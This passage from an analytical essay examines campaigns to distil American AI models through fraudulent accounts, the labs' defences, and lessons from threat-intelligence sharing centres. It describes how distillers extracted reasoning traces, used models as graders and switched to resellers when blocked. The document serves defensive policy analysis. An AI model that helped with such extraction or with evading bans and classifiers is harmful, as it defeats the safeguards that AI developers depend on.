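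The theory then predicts that capable labs will wait for each other, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. They published their results less than six weeks apart, and both rely on classifiers that screen for attempts to extract reasoning. Protecting its own lead was apparently reason enough for each lab to act. The best-shot problem may instead take the form of two labs paying for the same work.

To use another lab's method, a lab must still train classifiers on its own traffic, change its own service and answer to its own customers. A small lab can therefore read everything that OpenAI publishes and implement none of it. The adoption of defences follows the weakest-link rule even when their discovery does not.

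Publishing a defence can also weaken it, because distillers read the same papers. The deletions that Hartman and colleagues propose are meant to go unnoticed, and a copier who knows what to look for is more likely to notice them. A lab with this kind of defence therefore has a good reason to keep it secret, but then its competitors cannot benefit from the research.

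## What the recorded extraction campaigns show

Real distillers routinely choose among several labs, but no laboratory test has included that choice. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government published accounts of campaigns they had detected. These accounts help show which models distillers want and when labs respond, although all of them come from the defenders' side.

### The campaigns against Claude

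In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek.

All three wanted Claude's help with reasoning or programming. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and used the grades as rewards to train its own model by trial and error. Moonshot collected examples of programming, data analysis and computer use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use.

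Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A larger campaign followed. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote to two American senators on 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy office worker might also reach that number, so volume per account would not have revealed the campaign.

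### The government's list of teachers

In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The six are the four that Anthropic had named, plus StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies write that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The table combines their list with Anthropic's counts.

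| Accused company | American developers whose models it used | Period given by the agencies | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February and June |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | From mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, OpenAI | Late 2025 | Over 28.8 million |
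| MiniMax | Anthropic, Google | Late 2025 | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Anthropic, OpenAI | Late 2025 to early 2026 | – |
| Z.AI | Anthropic, OpenAI | By mid-2026 | – |

The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3, but most of them were not yet out when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls after the period the agencies give.

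The claim can still be true of later versions, because DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3. It updated R1 in May 2025, and that version could have used Claude 3.7 and the previews of Gemini 2.5, but not GPT-5. DeepSeek released V3.1 that August and an experimental V3.2 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so only the finished V3.2 of December 2025 could have learned much from Sonnet 4.5. Of the models on the list, the original R1 could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini".

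The advisory is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek kept distilling through 2025 than that distillation explains R1, the model that surprised the industry. There is other evidence for the earlier period. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI and Microsoft had found signs of DeepSeek using OpenAI's models and had blocked suspicious accounts.

Other entries are also imprecise. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher of MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out a few weeks earlier, so they must again mean a later version of M2. Their list for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Using that model requires no account and evades no defence, so the lists probably mix capability extraction with the use of free models.

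### The July campaign against OpenAI

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September differed from the others in aiming only at reasoning that the company hides. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the campaign's pattern. CyberScoop reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

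The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI has not published how many succeeded, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so the amount of reasoning the operators obtained is unknown. OpenAI also could not tell whether all the activity was related. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence for this and told CyberScoop that it would share nothing more for security reasons.

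In February, Anthropic was more open about how it had identified the companies. It matched network addresses and request details, and some of these details led to specific researchers at DeepSeek or fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check the matches, but they can judge whether the method is reasonable.

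### Strongest model or easiest route

In the earlier model, a distiller gains the quality of a lab's AI minus the cost imposed by the lab's defences. MiniMax's move fits this well. The new Claude model was better, its defences were presumably much the same, and MiniMax moved some of its traffic there within a day. But the earlier model implies that all the traffic should have moved, and over half stayed. The older Claude model may have been cheaper, or good enough for some tasks.

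Price seems to matter in general. The agencies' lists include small, inexpensive models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, alongside the strongest ones. A distiller that needs a million simple examples has no reason to pay for the strongest model. The agencies also report that the accused companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk.

The advisory says more about routes than about labs. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies spread their requests over the labs' own services, cloud platforms, aggregators and unauthorised resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one. This is displacement, but between routes to the same model. The model can allow for it by giving each lab several routes:

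G = maxᵢ(qᵢ − minᵣ dᵢᵣ),

where dᵢᵣ is the cost that a distiller faces in reaching lab i's model by route r. Suppose the cost is 5 on a lab's own service, 4 on a cloud platform and 1 through a reseller. The lab's effective defence is then 1. Raising the first figure from 5 to 8 inconveniences its direct customers and does nothing to the distiller.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet it has reported some 45 million exchanges with Chinese distillers. A congressional committee also found that restrictions were being evaded after the DeepSeek affair. According to ASIS International's summary of its report, American labs tightened access, but Chinese users and firms kept it through resellers and overseas intermediaries.

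The weakest-link rule therefore applies within each lab's own sales network as well as between labs. A lab can use contracts to influence its cloud partners and aggregators. It has much less influence over resellers because, as Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, they are paid per use and so earn more when they carry more distillation. Wildeford concludes that no single company can solve the problem.

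None of this shows whether distillers move from a strict lab to a lax one. To test this, researchers would need traffic data from at least two labs over the same period, before and after one of them tightened its rules, and no lab has published such data. Anthropic has reported the largest counts, possibly because distillers prefer Claude, because Anthropic looks harder, or because it is more willing to publish what it finds.

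### Several teachers at once

The evidence that distillers combine teacher models is stronger. Each of the six companies used models from at least two American developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot used models from four. The agencies believe the companies try to take the best features of each model.

When a distiller can copy different skills from different labs, one lab can protect its lead in a skill even if the others don't defend their models. Suppose lab A's model rates 10 at programming and 4 at making images, and lab B's rates 7 and 9. If neither lab defends its model, a distiller can learn programming from A and image-making from B, reaching 10 and 9. If A blocks all extraction, the distiller can still learn both skills from B, reaching 7 and 9. A keeps its 3-point lead in programming, and would need B's help only to push the distiller's programming below 7.

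The campaigns that Anthropic described all targeted the abilities it considers most distinctive in Claude, such as programming and tool use, so Anthropic had its own reasons to defend those abilities.

The evidence is not detailed enough to show how often distillers go to different labs for different skills. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the teacher models and the skills without matching them, so either company might have extracted the same skill from both Claude and GPT. Every leading lab sells many of these skills, including software engineering and reasoning.

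Running out of data from any one lab also doesn't seem to be why distillers combine teachers. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic alone and used Google's models as well. One lab's limits on volume were evidently loose enough to allow a large campaign, so labs could not rely on the total-effort rule here.

### Defences raised after the event

In the published accounts, labs usually strengthened their defences after an attack.

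| Period | Campaign | What the labs then did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 and early 2025 | DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI and Microsoft blocked accounts, and American labs tightened access |
| Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic made checks stricter for educational, security research and start-up accounts, and added detection tools |
| April to June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic announced new classifiers against the extraction of reasoning in October |
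| July 2026 | Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning | OpenAI banned accounts, fixed the flaw and tied reasoning to its original conversation in its November models |

The Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced its February measures, and it was almost twice as large as the three earlier campaigns combined. This suggests that the measures were not enough to deter a big company, though they may still have helped, since nobody knows how large the campaign would have been without them.

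OpenAI took up to 27 days to stop the July campaign after the earliest activity it observed. It may have noticed the campaign later and responded faster than that, because companies often find the first traces of an attack by searching old records. But the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled in the last few days, so the campaign was growing fast when OpenAI responded.

A lab that adds defences late is not necessarily underinvesting. Strict checks drive customers away, so a lab may sensibly wait to learn how distillers work before imposing them. Some protections were also in place from the start. OpenAI already hid its models' reasoning, and Anthropic already refused to sell in China. The labs adopted cheap or general defences in advance and more costly, specific ones after a loss. A lab that counted only its own losses would do this, but so would a poorly informed lab that counted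 everyone's.

A better test would be whether labs respond to attacks on their competitors. Other companies' models shared the flaw behind the July campaign against OpenAI, but nobody has published whether those companies fixed it promptly. If they did, the attack on OpenAI helped protect their models too.

The labs differ in what they do publicly. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the main advocates of the government's investigation, although the agencies also name Google's and xAI's models as teacher models. A company may defend itself quietly, so silence is weak evidence of low effort. Anthropic writes that it invests heavily in defence, but neither it nor OpenAI gives a spending figure in these accounts.

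### What mass bans achieve

OpenAI's count of banned accounts is the nearest thing to a regular measure of defensive effort. In November OpenAI reported that it was closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated groups, and that the number had risen sharply over the summer. So in a busy week it may ban as many accounts as Anthropic found in the three campaigns of February. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company closes a whole network at once so that distillers get less material, later and at a higher cost.

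How well bans work depends on how quickly distillers recover. Just Security writes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A rise in bans could mean that there are more distillers, or that OpenAI has become better at finding them.

It would be more informative to know how many answers a distiller gets from each account before losing it. Alibaba's operators averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, so they needed only 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. If a lab could stop each account after four requests, the same number of exchanges would take 7.2 million accounts. The users OpenAI observed on 24 and 25 July averaged four requests each, but that figure covers only two days of a campaign with a narrower target. Neither lab has published how long fraudulent accounts survive.

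Bans can also hit the wrong people. On 8 November many users complained on Chinese social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, in some cases without emailing them. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that the closed accounts included shared and resold ones, but also student accounts and some whose owners said they had only used them personally. OpenAI had not commented on the closures, so their link to distillation was a guess. A few days earlier it had started to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, which could also explain some of the closures.

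In a separate case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days, which is a long time for someone whose unfinished work is stored there.

OpenAI's new rules also widen what counts as a violation. Since 20 November, customers may not use its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, even if they do this for someone else and train no model themselves. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rules now also prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning. Clearer rules make it easier to close a reseller's account, but a lab still has to detect the reseller first.

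### How far to trust the defenders

The labs count only the extraction they detect. If Anthropic detected half of all extraction, the true total would be twice its figure, and if it detected a tenth, ten times its figure. A lab with poor detection would report few campaigns and look safe, so comparing labs by the campaigns they report could reward those that search least for extraction.

The counts may also be too high, because resellers mix distillers' requests with those of other customers, and staff at an accused company may use a model for ordinary work. The agencies write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. That may break Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't train a student model. None of the published totals separates distillation from these other uses.

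The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthened the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, and it sent its letter about Alibaba ahead of a Senate hearing on AI. OpenAI supports tighter export controls on chips and a law that would let the government impose sanctions for extraction. Both companies therefore have reason to publish large numbers, though that doesn't make the numbers false.

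The government's account matches the labs', but this adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the government may have relied on the labs' records. Anthropic's statement that other companies had seen the same actors is more useful, since those companies had their own traffic to compare. OpenAI also told a U.S. House committee about efforts by DeepSeek employees to reach American models, which fits Anthropic's account.

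The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Euronext's request for comment, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before CyberScoop published its report on the White House's accusation. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims about Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The accusation and the denial are both flat assertions, so they are hard to weigh against each other, and the companies may simply be following legal advice by not commenting.

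People also disagree about how wrong the conduct was. Fortune (2026), reporting on the February accusations, asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fraudulent accounts is easier to condemn than training a model on the outputs they collect.

### How much distillation explains

Extraction could be widespread and still contribute little to Chinese progress, but the agencies write that distillation significantly shortened development at the six companies and cut their costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. But DeepSeek had presented that figure as the cost of V3's final training run, and the agencies do not estimate what the missing data was worth.

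Extracted data cannot be the bulk of what DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models learn from. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, its 150,000 recorded exchanges with Claude would equal about 0.01 per cent of that. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, at the same length, would equal about 2 per cent of the same total. If extracted data matters a great deal, it must do so in the later stages of training, when relatively few good examples can change how a model works.

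Caixin Global reports the agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 in the late stages of training Kimi K3, through reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The timing would have been tight. A restriction on Fable 5 took effect on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and K3 was already being debated publicly by 23 July. If the restriction cut Moonshot off, it had to collect its data before 12 June. The claim is possible because late-stage training can be done in a few weeks, but a model of K3's size would have needed most of its training before Fable 5 could help.

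An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE thinks distillation has become less important as Chinese models approach the leaders and training relies more on reinforcement learning. The analyst argues that if copying answers were enough, anybody could easily catch up with K3 or Zhipu's GLM models by training on their outputs, and nobody has. This is a good argument against the idea that distillation alone explains the Chinese models' progress, but it does not show that a skilled developer gains little from it. The companies that could use the data best may be those that already have good engineers and many chips.

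Distillation can still be useful despite the shift to reinforcement learning, because a strong model can help with that kind of training too. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, and it warned that distillers also use its models to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. A few good grading decisions may help a model more than many copied answers, so DeepSeek's tiny share of the recorded exchanges is a poor guide to how much it gained.

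The number of exchanges in a campaign is also poor evidence that it succeeded. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that the number of Alibaba's exchanges made replication the clear goal. He may well be right, but we can't tell from the number how close Alibaba came. By Moonshot's own account, K3 still trailed both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

CNAS (2026) argues that extraction campaigns are worrying even if each yields only a small gain, because Chinese developers keep what they learn from each generation of American models and AI systems are starting to help build their successors. MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If that kind of help grows, gaining a few months now could be worth more than it was in 2024.

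This dispute affects how much effort labs should put into defence. In Varian's model, a lab's effort depends on what it stands to lose, and the evidence is consistent with very different estimates of that loss. A lab that agrees with the SiliconANGLE analyst would rationally spend much less on defence than one that agrees with CNAS, even if their businesses were identical. Under the weakest-link rule, the more sceptical lab's lower spending would determine how well both are protected.

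## The record of sector threat-intelligence sharing centres

A lab that is unsure how much extraction matters might spend more on defence if it could see what its competitors have seen. Companies in other industries have shared threat information for more than 25 years through sharing centres, which collect it from firms in one sector and pass it on to the others in that sector. American centres are often called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs).

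The idea of sector sharing centres dates from May 1998, when President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure such as banks, power grids and telephone networks. Private companies owned most of this infrastructure, and each saw only the attacks on itself. The directive encouraged every sector to set up its own centre, and the banks opened theirs in 1999.

### How a warning reaches the other members

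Suppose a bank's mail filter stops a message that links to a fake login page. An analyst records the indicators: the page's web address, its server's network address, and a hash of any attached file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, so exact copies have the same one.

The analyst then removes whatever other members don't need, such as the name of the employee who received the message, and often the name of the bank. In the United States this is partly a legal requirement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing threat information, but they must first remove personal details not directly related to the threat, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the auditors of seven federal bodies.

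Next, the bank marks the warning to show who may see it. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits a warning to the people who receive it directly, amber to their organisations and clients, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may see a warning marked clear.

The centre's analysts check the report, compare it with others and send it out by email or as a feed that members' security software can read. A member can then block the addresses and search its old records for them. The US Treasury searches both past and present activity for the indicators it receives.

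Government centres sometimes add information from classified sources. Analysts can remove the secret parts and release a suspicious address, but they may have to withhold the reason for suspecting it, which leaves the recipient with no way to judge how dangerous the address is.

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, followed warnings along this kind of chain. They submitted programs containing traceable network addresses to the security industry, then tracked who passed the addresses on and what happened to them. Once a warning had spread, somebody almost always disrupted the threat. The weak point was the earlier sharing step, where some security companies passed on only part of what they had extracted. These results are encouraging for labs, but security companies make money by blocking threats, whereas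 a lab loses a customer when it closes an account.

### Four centres and who pays for them

FS-ISAC, the centre for banks, has grown to around 5,000 member firms in dozens of countries and charges dues that rise with a member's size. Health-ISAC, which started in 2010 and serves hospitals, insurers and drug makers, also relies on dues.

The electricity centre, E-ISAC, is part of NERC, the body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC gets most of its money from compulsory charges that end up on electricity bills, so a utility can't save money by ignoring the centre. Many large utilities also take part in a Department of Energy programme that puts devices at the edge of their networks to collect indicators, so staff don't have to decide each time whether an incident is worth reporting.

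State and local governments had the most generous arrangement until 2025, when their centre, MS-ISAC, was free to join because the federal government paid for much of it. In March 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut $10 million, about half of the budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). These figures imply that the centre cost about $20 million a year, or about $1,100 for each of its 18,500 members.

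The centre's parent organisation, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, spent about $1 million a month to keep it going and started charging fees. The lowest fee, for bodies with budgets under $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the budget of a town that spends $500,000.

Cybersecurity Dive compared the membership on the day the federal funding ended with the membership about eight months later.

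| | When federal funding ended | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Local bodies covered by a statewide membership | – | 2,895 |

The centre lost about 70 per cent of its members. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so almost 500 local bodies lost their access. Kentucky left because it judged that membership wasn't an effective use of money. Yet according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*, 95 per cent of members had said that their security would suffer without the centre. They were praising a service they got for free, so the departures are probably a better guide to what members would pay. But the departures are a poor guide to the service's value, because many governments had already settled their budgets for the year, and because a town deciding whether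 to leave considers the warnings it will miss but not the warnings its own systems would have given to others.

Fifteen states dealt with the second problem by buying membership for every public body in the state, and a sixteenth had done the same by November. These purchases cover more than half of the remaining members. A single buyer that considers the benefit to the whole group can therefore replace thousands of separate decisions to pay or leave. The large lab played a similar role when it subsidised the small one in the weakest-link example.

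The centre seems to have lost a much smaller share of its data than of its members. It still collects data from roughly 400,000 computers and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. If 70 per cent of members can leave with so little effect on the data, most of them were contributing little. But the members who left no longer receive the centre's warnings.

The Center for Internet Security, which operates MS-ISAC, argues in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the overall effect on its intelligence was minimal. It had already dropped or restricted several sources, some of them federal. Those federal sources had supplied over 35 per cent of its data, but less than 2 per cent of that was both unique and shareable. The Center now sells memberships and has a strong incentive to reassure buyers, but its figures on duplication are consistent with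 federal agencies' complaints about one another's data.

### The US government's automated programme

The 2015 law also required the Department of Homeland Security to build a channel for exchanging threat information with companies. CISA, part of the department, opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. Participants pay nothing, and their computers exchange indicators with CISA's in a standard format. The table's figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general.

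| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

The swings in the last column come from single contributors. The total fell by 92 per cent in 2022 because a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity company joined that March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one for all participants. Without that company, the total for 2024 would have been below 2.3 million. Under the best-shot rule, a group can do well with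 one large contributor, but it has few other contributions to rely on when that member leaves.

The inspector general blamed the fall in participants on CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep them. Poor outreach explains slow growth better than it explains the loss of half the participants in 2021, and the quality of the indicators may have mattered more. According to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), agencies and companies complained that most indicators from 2019 and 2020 had too little context to act on. The auditors attributed the lack of context partly to a staff shortage. CISA also could not confirm its indicator counts for those two years, so the jump to 12 million in 2020 is uncertain.

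The 2025 joint review contains similar complaints. The Commerce Department often couldn't tell whether an indicator was still relevant. The Treasury's security centre reported that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active, and chose to get its indicators through an outside aggregator instead of AIS. CISA has since started attaching its own opinion score to each indicator so participants can filter out doubtful ones.

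The private participants who spoke to the inspector general found AIS useful. But the auditors approached 135 participants and only 10 replied, so we know little about what the other 125 thought.

AIS costs about $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The per-participant figure overstates the cost of reaching an organisation, because some participants are sharing centres and security companies that pass the indicators on. Legal protection and a free service were not enough to attract many companies, and AIS had 252 non-federal participants at its peak.

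### How far threat feeds overlap, and how fast they are

Sharing adds information only if firms see different attacks. Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses over almost eight months in 2017 and 2018. They grouped the feeds by the type of activity reported, such as spam or password guessing. Among addresses reported for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73 per cent appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88 per cent for password guessing and over 97 per cent for spam and the other types.

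Expensive feeds also overlap little. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared data from two leading vendors. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators for those groups appeared in both vendors' data.

Low overlap can mean that each feed covers a different part of the threat, which makes pooling them very valuable, or that every feed misses most of it. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 addresses and have 50 in common. If each were a random sample of the same attackers' addresses, each would contain about 5 per cent of them, so there would be about 20,000 in total, and the two feeds together would miss about 90 per cent. Real feeds aren't random samples, because vendors have different customers, so overlap makes coverage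 look worse than it is.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that the public reports of leading security companies contributed 29.6 percentage points of coverage. Without those reports, the best single source was the government's alert service, with 27.8 per cent. A centre that only forwards what security companies and governments have already published therefore adds convenience more than knowledge.

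Adding members doesn't necessarily help. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition attracted over 4,000 volunteers, but *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that the coalition mostly collected information the industry already had.

Sharing can also be slow. In the comparison of the two vendors, indicators that appeared in both took over a month on average to get from one to the other, although this rests on only 44 indicators. The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI lasted at most 27 days, so a warning that took a month would have reached other labs after it had ended. Sector groups may be faster. A team leader at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that the company often heard of threats from its sector's own network before its paid suppliers reported them. Larger feeds aren't always faster, since one of the smallest feeds in Li and colleagues' study was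 as quick as feeds more than ten times its size.

Errors also spread through feeds. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that could not have been in use on the public internet at the time, and 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites. A firm that blocked every address on one of those 21 feeds would cut its staff off from ordinary services. A similar mistake among labs would be worse for the victim, because a business that one lab wrongly reported as a distiller could lose access to several labs' models at once.

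Labs' indicators would probably overlap more than these feeds do, because distillers have only a few strong models to choose from, while hackers attack thousands of unrelated organisations. Anthropic reported that other companies had seen some of the same actors. Shared payment details are also harder to replace than a network address. Nobody has published a measurement of this overlap, though it would be one of the most useful numbers for deciding how much sharing between labs is worth.

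### Whether sharing replaces spending or encourages it

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that share security information. Each benefits from part of what the other spends on security, so each can spend less than it would alone. Security can still rise, depending on how the chance of a breach responds to spending.

The formula from the three-lab example can illustrate this. Suppose two labs each have the large lab's stake of 10, so that without sharing each makes 2.30 units of effort and is 90 per cent protected. If sharing gives each lab half the benefit of the other's work, the effort that protects it is

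E = own effort + 0.5 × the other lab's effort.

With sharing, each lab makes only 1.54 units of effort, and both are still 90 per cent protected. Each lab's payoff rises from 6.70 to 7.46. A drop in spending after labs start to share is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. But the labs still underinvest slightly, because neither counts the benefit of its work to the other. They would do best at 1.81 units each, which would give them 93 per cent protection.

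A bigger difficulty is that each lab would like to receive information without giving any. If one lab stops sharing and the other continues, the lab that stopped keeps its 90 per cent protection with 1.15 units of effort and gets 7.85. The other has to return to 2.30 units and gets 6.70, as both labs do if neither shares. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that firms will try to free ride like this unless they are rewarded for sharing.

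Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reach a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms compete on price, and customers prefer a more secure product. Sharing makes both products more attractive and eases the pressure to cut prices, so each firm has more to gain from investing in security. Sharing and investment reinforce each other, and a firm that does more of one leads its competitor to do more as well. The benefits are larger for big firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes.

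Leading AI models are close substitutes, but the rest of the argument does not apply well to extraction. A bank's customers want their money to be safe, whereas a lab's customers gain nothing directly when the lab stops a distiller, and some leave because of the checks. This removes the main reason to expect that sharing threat intelligence would raise spending on defence.

Sharing might also lead labs to spend less on finding campaigns and more on stopping them. An indicator is useless without staff to investigate it and close the accounts, and good indicators let each of those staff achieve more. Labs also have a motive to share that is missing from the model of Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, in which a breach harms only the firm that suffers it. A lab that helps another block a distiller also slows down a rival of its own.

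### Safer or only better informed

Most of the record covers activity, such as the participants and indicators that auditors count and the alerts and sensors that centres count. None of these figures measures how many attacks failed because of a warning. The joint review of 2025 also looked for prosecutions. Senior prosecutors could not recall any computer intrusion case in which information shared under the 2015 law was used as evidence, though criminal evidence was never the main purpose of sharing.

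CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with companies in 2024 after concluding that any assumed successes could not justify the cost in technology and staff. This is the clearest official judgement on results, though it covers only a narrow part of the system.

In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) trace the problem to missing statistics. Health officials know roughly how many people caught measles last year, so they can tell whether a vaccine works. But nobody knows how many data breaches there were, because organisations define a breach differently, report inconsistently and fail to notice many of them.

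Better counts would not settle whether membership works, because members differ from non-members. A firm that joins a centre probably has a larger security team and would suffer less even without the warnings. Membership also affects the count, since a well-informed firm notices more attacks and may look less safe as a result. If attackers shifted to firms outside the centre, membership could also look effective even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

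The collapse in MS-ISAC's membership offers an unusual chance to study the effects of membership. Towns in states that bought statewide membership stayed in whether or not they cared about security, while many similar towns across the border lost their membership. Comparing the two groups' insurance claims, or the days their services were down, would avoid much of the bias that arises when members choose to join. Differences between the states, possibly including how much they spend on security, could still affect the results, and the towns that left have lost sensors that would have recorded some of the attacks.

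### What went with active sharing

The evidence on what makes members share comes from a few centres with different purposes, so it suggests conditions for success without proving them.

Trust seems to matter most, and it is easier to build in a closed group. Some agencies in AIS would share with other federal agencies but not with the wider public collection, and some had rules that limited sharing to their own sector. Private companies feared that cooperating with the authorities would cause trouble with regulators or harm their business. According to the joint review, some also worried about antitrust law.

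Anonymity has helped less than one might expect. CISA needs a company's consent before it reveals the company's identity to other federal bodies, but companies evidently remained reluctant to share. Hiding the source also makes an indicator less useful, because recipients can't ask the source for context, and missing context was the most persistent complaint about AIS. A group of five or six labs would also have trouble keeping a source anonymous, because a detailed description of an attack on a model would usually reveal whose model it was.

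Paid analysts can provide some of that context without naming the source. MS-ISAC's staff combine reports, remove stale indicators and tell members about an unfamiliar attack while still helping the first victim. Customers value this work. The 14 professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed for their study of paid vendors cared more about saving their analysts' time than about having the longest list of threats. Sending out everything takes up more of that time, and the Energy Department reported that industry partners were tired of the number of indicators.

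Large groups bring more readers than contributors. The 4,000 volunteers of the coronavirus coalition mostly passed on existing material, and AIS depended on one large supplier at a time. A centre with the three or four labs that see most of the traffic might therefore detect distillers nearly as well as one with fifty members, but it would be less able to block them, because they could still use any lab or reseller outside it.

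Reciprocity is the hardest feature to judge from this record. AIS gave its feed to anyone who signed the terms, including participants who sent nothing back, and a handful of participants supplied nearly everything. That looks like free riding, though a small organisation may have nothing new to report. This question doesn't arise with sensors, because members contribute by having them installed. Labs could copy this by having software automatically compare coded payment details across companies, if the law allows it.

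### Why a centre can't make a careless member improve

A centre can warn a member about an attack, but it cannot inspect the member's defences or fine it for ignoring the warning. Its only sanction is expulsion, which further weakens a member whose defences are already weak. Thousands of local governments lost the alerts when they left MS-ISAC, and some may also find insurance harder to afford because insurers consider membership.

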